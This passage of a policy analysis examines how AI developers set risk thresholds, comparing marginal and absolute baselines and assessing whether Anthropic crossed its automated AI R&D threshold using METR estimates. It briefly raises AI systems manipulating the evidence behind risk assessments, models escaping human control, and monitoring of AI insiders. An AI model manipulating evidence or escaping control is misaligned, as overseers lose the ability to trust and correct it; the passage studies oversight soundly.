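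Microsoft's baseline rises whenever somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so a model that would count as adding serious risk in January could count as adding little in June. Meta's wording could exclude even more models. If two equally dangerous models are available, an attacker could replace either one with the other, so on a literal reading neither meets the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

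### Ten models that each pass

Suppose a policy allows each new model to add up to 10% to the risk from the models before it. If ten models in a row each add the full 10%, the risk grows to about 2.6 times the starting level (1.1^10), even though every model stayed within the limit. A company that released the tenth model first would have exceeded the limit, because that single release would have added about 160%.

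Alaga and Chen describe this danger, in which each model looks safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable. This could happen quickly. Four leading models came out during Active Site's eight weeks, and at that pace ten would come out in about five months. A company that kept the original baseline and allowed a total increase of 50% would have stopped at the fifth model.

Small steps are also much harder to measure than the accumulated increase. Active Site's internet-only group had a 6.6% success rate. By a standard calculation, a trial starting from that rate would need about 23,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase, to about 7.3%. It would need about 145 in each group to detect the accumulated increase, to about 17%. No laboratory will train 46,000 novices to check one model, so a company using a post-AI baseline could not confirm by trial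 that a model had stayed within its 10% limit. A company that compared the newest model with no AI at all would need a trial only about twice the size of Active Site's.

Calculating the absolute risk from either ratio also requires knowing how many groups try, which uplift trials don't measure, and how often they would succeed anyway. If ten groups each make one attempt per decade with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1 per decade. Multiplying each group's chance by 2.6 raises this to 0.26. If only one group tries, the same multiplier raises the expected number from 0.01 to 0.026.

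### When an equal model is already available

Companies have a reasonable argument for considering what is already available. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one good model. If such a model is free to download, a second company that blocks the same help hinders honest biologists and does little to stop the attacker. Added risk is also generally easier to measure than absolute risk, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence. They think companies are generally sensible to measure it.

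They object to policies that let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that this does "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also say publicly that it has done so and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". If every other company followed that rule, they could all end up with safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful developer.

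To use the clause properly, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, for example, it could not determine whether the model had crossed a threshold, and it knew far more about that model than about anyone else's. Competitors may exaggerate their models' abilities and keep some of their safeguards secret. A company that wants to save money also has a motive to conclude that a rival's safeguards are weak.

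Those are estimation problems, and sharing test results would reduce them. But the argument can fail even when all the estimates are right. For a second dangerous model to add nothing to the risk of misuse, attackers must know about the first one, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, a terrorist may well try the most famous chatbot without knowing that an obscure one would be more useful.

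A second model adds to the risk of accidents. If two companies each have a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one model escapes is 1.99%. The second company therefore adds almost as much risk as it would if the first had not been reckless. The harm from bad medical advice also grows as more people receive it.

Some critics argue that AI developers can't morally excuse unsafe practices by pointing to competitors who are just as unsafe, however small the added risk. Williams and colleagues give a legal example. A worker is exposed to asbestos in five mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that precautions there would not have saved the worker, but courts in some countries would hold all five owners liable. Williams and colleagues also doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator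 to let it cut safety because a rival had killed more passengers.

A defender of marginal risk can fairly answer that blame is irrelevant if withholding one model would save nobody, assuming other companies' behaviour stays fixed. But a release can become part of the baseline against which the next company judges its own model, and that company may then drop safeguards it would otherwise have kept. If so, an estimate that leaves out this effect will be too low, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

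A company estimates how much the risk would change if it withheld its own model. A regulator can restrain all the companies at once, so it should compare the present risk with the risk if all of them held back. Adding up the companies' estimates won't give it that figure. If two companies have equal models, each company's added risk is zero because the other model would still be available, but removing both could prevent an attack.

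### Anthropic's move away from a unilateral commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following "unilaterally".

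Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The old commitment was already less firm than this account suggests. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". That exception covered much the same situation, but the new policy drops the general commitment before the situation has occurred, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic has broken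 its word.

In exchange, the company agreed to analyse in its Risk Reports the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to acknowledge when its models pose "significant risks in absolute terms", even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. If the risk from the industry is high and Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. If its small share is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Mowshowitz welcomed the fact that the August report included both absolute and marginal risk.

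Stating the absolute risk lets readers notice when it changes. In April, Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and in September it used the phrase "low, but still not negligible". Stating the risk does not limit it, however, because the policy sets no level at which Anthropic would have to stop.

An absolute estimate can also be wrong because it leaves something out. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse. But the February Risk Report had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low.

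### A threshold that moved

Better checking would not have settled where to put the threshold for new weapons. In April the threshold applied to any model that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted in the Mythos Preview system card that, on a very literal reading, that model and many others already gave such help because they made people more productive in general. In May the company changed the wording so that a model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

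Two parts of the change could work against Anthropic by making the threshold easier to meet. The new threshold covers weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19, while the old one required damage far beyond that. It also assumes a well-resourced team rather than a moderately resourced one, and such a team may need less help from the model. But the new threshold counts a much narrower kind of help. According to The Next Web, the August Risk Report says that Anthropic's models may give relevant groups significant uplift without meeting the new threshold.

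Anthropic had a good reason to change the wording, since a threshold that any useful research assistant crosses gives an overseer little information. Mowshowitz accepts substitution for experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering no others. He would also like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count. A company that rewrites a rule just as its models reach it may be correcting a mistake or avoiding an inconvenience, and outsiders can't easily tell which. They could tell more easily if the company kept reporting results under the old wording for about a year after adopting the new one.

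### Keeping the old baseline in view

Trials could compare a new model with both baselines at little extra cost. A trial with three groups, one with the internet, one with last year's best model and one with the new model, would measure both the total change and the change since last year's model, though the second much less precisely. METR's researcher says that most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. He proposes two large trials a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each release. For models that a company can still restrict after release, finding a problem a few months late may be tolerable.

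Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest for a company to do alone. If other developers have used up a 50% allowance, a careful company that stops will not bring the total down. A limit on the total works only if it binds every developer, which is why Anthropic says in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee every leading developer.

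## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

One threshold in Anthropic's policy depends on how fast its own models improve. Anthropic has detailed records of that speed, whereas nobody can count the groups that would make a biological weapon if they could. If AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, the other dangers in the policy, including weapons, could develop faster than anyone can prepare for them.

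On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. For months before, the company and METR had been looking at estimates very close to 2, the value at which the threshold applies. They were unsure of the estimates, and the policy is somewhat unclear about what to compare them with.

### What counts as double

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one of the two ways to cross the threshold is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic does not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model in November, is close to being able to do this.

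The other way to meet the threshold is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

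Anthropic explains "double" with an example. In an ordinary year, a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of nine times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). A reader who took "double" to mean an eighteenfold gain would think the threshold had been reached at only about 1.3 times the ordinary rate (log 18 / log 9).

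Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is different from reaching the threshold, and the same example helps explain why. If computing power still triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27 in one year, which would ordinarily take three. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement probably takes more than triple the work from each of them. Doubling each researcher's output would therefore leave a company well short of the threshold.

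### The April and July wordings

The policy took its present form with version 3.0 in February 2026, and Anthropic had revised it four times by July. The Risk Report of that month mainly considered full automation, which METR (2026) criticised as too narrow. By April a large enough speed-up was sufficient to cross the threshold, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) shows. The July version makes that route harder to meet in two places:

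| Condition | Version 3.1 (April) | Version 3.4 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| The pace must be double | the pace expected without significant AI help | that pace, and also the fastest extended pace seen without such help |
| If the trend continues, it | "could lead to even greater acceleration" | "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

The first change matters if research is getting harder. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of capabilities. The easy ideas have run out, so the gain would now be 5 points without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. This pace satisfies the April comparison because it is double what it would be without AI, but it fails the July one because it is no faster than before. Under the present policy, AI can be responsible for half of all progress without taking the company over the threshold, as long as the pace is steady or slowing.

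That is sensible if the threshold is meant to warn of runaway progress, since a steady pace doesn't qualify. The new comparison is also easier to check, because Anthropic can look up how fast its models improved in the past but can only guess how fast they would improve today without AI.

Dependence on AI is also a concern. Anthropic writes in the same policy that, at this threshold, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. A company that would lose half its progress without AI may already be in that position, even if its pace is steady. Measuring the pace more accurately can't show whether the threshold should apply to speed or to dependence on AI.

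### From "not yet" to about twice

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July, that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

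The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but "not yet" suggests that there is some way to go. The estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and the error in any measurement of progress is probably far larger than that. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Thresholds encourage this sort of reporting because people focus on which side of the line an estimate is on rather than how far off it could be.

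METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though it did not mean that this was likely. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

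The same day METR released a broader study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures. They rely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many test suites into a single score. METR compared how fast the score has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and then:

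| Basis of the estimate | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to test suites less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them flawed. The first explanation would mean there was an estimation error, which careful retesting of the old models could correct.

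The measured acceleration depends partly on where the analyst bends the trend line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, gives Anthropic's figures from the spring for two possible bends. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the index's rise went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, an acceleration of 1.86 times. With the bend at the next model, Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times. The second figure depends heavily on a single jump between two models released two months apart. More models will make the bend easier to place, so this part of the uncertainty should shrink even if the definitions stay the same.

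Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an outsider who looked only at the public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. He thinks recent internal models rule out that account. Including them raises the estimate from roughly 1.7 times, in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

METR found other evidence more informative than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. It says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown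 calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR lives on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it access and free use of their models. That is some reassurance about METR's motives, but readers still can't check whether the hidden evidence justifies moving from 1.9 to "about 2", or whether it should have widened the range.

### Which past, and which kind of progress

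In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Her reading is reasonable on the main estimate, which is that the pace has roughly doubled, and METR thinks AI is most of the reason. Whether a doubled pace is enough to cross the threshold depends on some choices about the baseline.

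People describe the baseline differently. Cotra gives it as the twelve months before October 2025, while Chan and Huamani write that progress is twice as fast as a year earlier. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz both give the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025. The start date matters because progress has not been steady. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A baseline that reached further back would include slower years and make the recent speed-up look bigger. The July wording rules that out by specifying the fastest extended pace, so METR's choice of a mostly fast period suits the policy fairly well.

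It suits the policy less well if AI was already helping in 2024 and 2025. The spring figures of 15.5 and 28.8 points a year give an acceleration of 1.86 times. If AI was responsible for a fifth of the earlier progress, the pace without AI would have been 12.4 points a year, and the acceleration 2.3 times. The same two measurements can therefore fall below or above the threshold, depending on how much AI contributed to the earlier progress.

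The threshold also has a problem in the other direction. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, although it believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. METR also thinks that other causes played a part in late 2025. If that pace lasted for three model generations before AI's help became "significant", it could count as the fastest extended pace without AI, and progress would have to double again to reach the threshold. The policy gives no number for how much help is "significant", although it gives one for "extended".

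The comparison with today's pace without AI is stricter still. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. Lorica is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so the current pace is about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. On these figures Anthropic has doubled its old pace but not the pace it would have today without AI, and the July wording requires both. If AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet both requirements.

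Anthropic might answer that the pace it would "expect" without AI means a projection of the old trend. This reading has some support. If the comparison were with today's pace minus AI's help, any doubling would be due to AI by definition, and the policy would have little need for a separate test of whether automation plausibly explains much of it. But if the comparison is with the old trend, the extra comparison added by July changes rather little. More data from the index would not settle which comparison Anthropic means, but Anthropic could clarify this in a sentence.

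METR's conclusion is also narrower than the threshold. It is about well-specified tasks, where it is clear what a good answer looks like, while the threshold refers to AI capabilities in aggregate. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If models are improving twice as fast at writing code to a specification and only slightly faster at deciding which experiment to run, the index could give a very precise 2 while capabilities as a whole improve less than twice as fast. To find out, testers would need a different set of tasks and would have to decide how much weight to give each kind.

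### What eight times as much code implies

The policy distinguishes the pace of progress from researchers' productivity, but productivity is easier for outsiders to estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the true gain.

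Kwa estimates "serial uplift", and Redwood Research explains what a fourfold serial uplift would mean. The company would be equally happy with no AI at all if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour, meetings and thinking included. To get from code to serial uplift, Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which treats research as a combination of code and everything else:

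uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code gives an uplift of only about 2.8 (the square root of 8), because the other half of the job goes no faster.

The formula assumes a middling answer to how well code can stand in for other work, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution of 1. It turns out that the assumption hardly matters:

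| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so it takes an enormous speed-up for them to produce eight times as much code. A smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because they then spend more of their time coding. The two effects nearly cancel at an eightfold increase, because the uplift is least sensitive to the elasticity of substitution near an increase of e², or about 7.4 times. Kwa calls this a coincidence, and the answer would have been much less certain if the increase had been fiftyfold.

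The result is more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa is very uncertain about that share but sets it at half. A share of one third would give an uplift of exactly 2, and a share of 70% would give 4.3. Records of how researchers spent their time before AI would narrow the range, if Anthropic has any.

AI probably helps more with unimportant code than with important code, which lowers the uplift estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines to a finished piece of work. Dividing by a rough middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the growth, because output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by the spring, and AI was already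 writing most of the code at the start of that rise.

Researchers may also be writing code they barely need, because it now takes little effort or is fun. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Nate Rush, a colleague, gives these doubts more weight. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, Rush reckons the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, which would make the uplift about 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, which could be too high, but could also be too low because it assumes AI helps only with code. If AI also made researchers 30% more productive in the rest of the job, the basic figure would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

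Most of this is ordinary estimation, and Anthropic could improve it by checking a sample of old and new code for length and usefulness. But even a perfect figure for uplift would be the wrong number to compare with the threshold. An uplift of 2.8 would not necessarily mean that Anthropic had crossed its threshold of 2 in the spring. In April the company described its progress as "well short of" an AI-driven doubling, and that could be true even with an uplift of 2.8.

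Kwa converts uplift into the pace of research with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which pace is roughly labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. In Anthropic's example, computing power supplies half of ordinary progress, so algorithmic research has to go three times as fast to double overall progress. Under the same formula, that takes an uplift of about 7.4.

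Cotra reasons in the opposite direction. If capabilities are improving twice as fast, she argues, algorithmic progress must be 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally to that progress, labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of that speed-up. She then raises the figure to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, which she finds a surprisingly good match, though METR's programmers were also sure that AI had sped them up.

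Kwa's figure of 2.5 and Cotra's figure of 10 are hard to reconcile. Kwa's is for the spring and Cotra's is for October, so some of the difference may be real growth. AI may also help with much more than code, in which case Kwa's method misses most of the gain. But if researchers are only 2.5 or 3 times as productive, then either the pace of capabilities progress has not doubled or something besides AI contributed more to the doubling than METR thinks. Neither calculation is precise enough to overturn METR's estimate, because each relies on a share that is assumed to be a half and that nobody has measured well.

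### Meeting the threshold in advance

Zinner traced the wording through three versions of the documents Anthropic filed before selling its shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second amendment, on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and "what we expect from future models", not on anything its existing models had done.

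In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because this one concerns a single model and the other concerns the pace at which models improve. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

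Anthropic had good reason to rely on expectations. It calls the scores of released models "lagging indicators", because the research behind them is finished before anyone can measure the result. A company that waited for three generations of models to confirm a doubling might act a year late. Anthropic had already missed one acceleration until after it happened, which gave it more reason not to wait for the next. Relying on expectations was also within the policy, which has allowed Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling since at least April.

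But a determination about future models needs a different kind of evidence, because METR's 1.9 describes the past year. That figure can support a forecast, but even a more precise figure would not establish how fast the next models will improve. Anthropic has forecasts, and METR saw some of them but could not describe them in public. The filing does not identify the models in question or state how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. Outsiders therefore can't use later results to check whether Anthropic was right. They could if Anthropic published even a simple prediction, such as an index score for a given month with a range around it. The company would not have to reveal how it intends to reach that score.

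At least two forecasts in this area have been too low. Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These errors are a reason to declare the threshold met early, though two errors in the same direction are weak evidence about the next forecast.

In August Mowshowitz had predicted that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. The stricter July wording looked like an example of this. Anthropic's determination in November looks more like the opposite, since the company declared the threshold met when it could have pointed to its newest model and said nothing had happened yet. Anthropic may have had mixed motives, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to tell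 investors about risks, and meeting this threshold has milder consequences for Anthropic than one might think.

### What Anthropic now has to do

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company plans to complete ambitious security research projects aimed at keeping out the world's best-equipped attackers. To have what it calls "eyes on everything", it will also keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own AI systems.

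Two of the other plans are about testing. Anthropic will systematically assess its models' alignment, partly by studying their internal workings and by attacking its own auditing methods to test them. It also intends to become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants combined in its established bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting such weaknesses. This second goal has a clear reference point because the company can compare its discoveries with those of the participants, provided it doesn't let the programmes shrink.

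Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that neither its own staff, including the chief executive, nor even groups backed by leading states could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that its models have not picked up dangerous goals in training. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards alone, for the same reason that it moved towards considering marginal risk for weapons.

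As an exception, Anthropic must delay development and release as needed if it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, though it may stop waiting earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If several companies are within a few months of each other, this exception may never apply.

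The firmest new duty is outside review. When a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that matter to the conclusion, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment on it publicly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers must also say whether the redactions were justified, which would be useful after a year in which most of the best evidence stayed hidden.

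It is less clear whether the duty applies yet. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D". Anthropic has concluded that the company met the threshold through its expected pace, but that its newest released model did not. Under a literal reading, Anthropic could be over the threshold without having a highly capable model. Anthropic has said that it is still "evaluating the implications", and METR's review of the August report suggests that the company may accept outside scrutiny either way. But the next Risk Report is due within six months of the last one, and Anthropic should clarify in its policy before then whether meeting the threshold through expected pace brings the same duties as having a model that meets it.

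## Whether the two faults can always be told apart

More data would show how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but not which pace its policy compares them with. All the cases so far have involved this distinction between a bad estimate and a wrong reference point. Several arguments, some much older than AI, suggest that the distinction does not always hold.

### Calling every fault a bad estimate

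A sceptic could argue that there is only one fault, because overseers ultimately care about a quantity such as expected harm, the average harm across possible outcomes weighted by their probability. On this view, a company that tests its chatbot on the wrong prompts has estimated expected harm badly, and so has a city that compares driverless cars with the wrong human drivers.

Even a misplaced threshold fits this argument. Suppose a regulator can require a $3 million fix that removes all of a chatbot's harmful answers, and each percentage point of harmful answers does $1 million of damage. The fix is worth its cost once the rate exceeds 3%:

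threshold = cost of the fix / damage per percentage point

A regulator who sets the threshold at 10% has in effect estimated the damage at $300,000 per point, less than a third of the true figure.

The sceptic's arithmetic is correct, but the regulator still has to decide what to do next. She needs to study what harmful answers do to people. Testing another 100,000 prompts would help only if she were unsure of the rate of harmful answers. Calling both faults "estimation errors" hides that they need different work, often by different people. The damage per point is a reference-point question for testers who count harmful answers, but an estimation problem for economists who study the damage. This causes no confusion as long as each group states which quantity it is measuring.

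Some industries set thresholds in terms of harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once per billion flight hours. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which treat what a model can do as a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible, and often neglect outside factors such as who might want to cause it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that capability tests do not necessarily replace estimates of risk.

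A threshold based on harm is a better reference point, but it makes the estimate harder. To show by observation alone that an aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion standard, at the usual 95% level, engineers would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying. They can instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts, but nobody has comparable rates for the steps between a chatbot's answer and a catastrophe. An AI company that replaced its capability threshold with one for expected harm might therefore have to guess at the right quantity after giving up a good estimate of the wrong one. An overseer who recognizes only one kind of fault will find it hard to judge whether that change is an improvement.

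The reply to the sceptic fails when people disagree about the deeper quantity. Suppose one version of a chatbot gives harmful answers to 20 in every 10,000 users, whoever they are. A new version lowers the average to 10, but the rate is 55 for the tenth of users who write in a minority language and 5 for everyone else. Someone who wants the least total harm will prefer the new version, while someone who thinks a product shouldn't endanger one group far more than others will prefer the old one. Both know all the rates exactly, so neither has made an estimation error, and neither can show that the other has the wrong reference point because they have no agreed target.

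Ziosi and colleagues describe disputes of this kind. A model's performance alone doesn't reveal threats to fundamental rights, and researchers see serious difficulties in translating these threats into the usual terms of risk management. Researchers also disagree about whose values a model should follow. Some propose designs that balance competing views, while others dismiss this as "pluralism washing" because it doesn't change the imbalance of power in the industry. Research can inform these choices, but someone with authority has to make them.

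Other people deny that a threshold has to estimate anything. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) links proposals for "red lines" in AI to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. Someone who believes that no state may ever use chemical weapons did not reach that view by estimating harm, and a study showing that one attack would save lives would not persuade them that the line was in the wrong place. So the sceptic is wrong to assume that everyone ultimately cares only about expected harm.

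### One event in two classes

Another argument starts from how people estimate probabilities. A forecaster usually counts how often similar events have happened, and the estimate depends on which events count as similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argues in "The reference class problem is your problem too" (2007) that it affects every major account of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. If he is right, every estimate depends on a choice of reference, so an overseer can't get the estimate right first and choose the reference point afterwards.

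Suppose a company plans to let an AI agent work on its customer database overnight. This agent has failed in 2% of its jobs, none of which involved a database. Across all AI agents, 10% of database jobs have failed. One forecaster gives every job by this agent a 2% chance of failure, another gives every database job a 10% chance, and both have been right on average for years. The company requires a person to watch any job with more than a 5% chance of failure, so the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions about whether someone must watch this one. More records of the same two kinds would make both figures more precise but would not make them agree.

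Combining the classes sometimes gives the answer. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, quote a puzzle about a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only ten paid for. Ten of those attending were boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he did not pay seems to be 99% if he is classed as an attendee, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. Together, the counts prove that he paid. If he hadn't, the nine scouts and two Canadians who paid would be eleven different people, but only ten people paid. If 20 people had paid, the counts would not settle whether Alfred did.

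Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, accepts that every probability depends on which facts the forecaster takes into account. This is true even of roulette. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results better than the standard odds, and used it successfully in casinos. But Höltgen doesn't consider the reference class problem a real problem, because a forecaster can choose a method that is calibrated on the cases that matter. Predictions are calibrated on a set of cases, in Höltgen's sense, if

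sum of the predicted probabilities = number of events that occur

Höltgen proves that if this holds separately for each group of cases with the same stakes, the expected total of gains and losses equals the actual total. Suppose the company's agent does 1,000 jobs over the next year and 20 fail, so the 2% forecast is calibrated overall. Ten of the failures are among 100 database jobs, where each failure costs $100,000, and the other ten are among 900 ordinary jobs, where each costs $1,000. Giving every job a 2% chance of failure implies losses of $218,000, but the actual losses are $1,010,000. A forecaster who gave database jobs 10% and the others 1.1% would have predicted the total almost exactly.

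The objection is therefore right that every estimate involves a choice of reference, but the decision being made often determines which one to use. A company deciding whether to supervise database jobs needs forecasts that are calibrated on database jobs. If all its jobs had the same stakes and it only wanted to know how many would fail, the overall failure rate would be enough. Choosing the wrong reference class is a fault in the reference point, because more records from that class won't correct it. The same issue arose in choosing which human drivers to compare driverless cars with.

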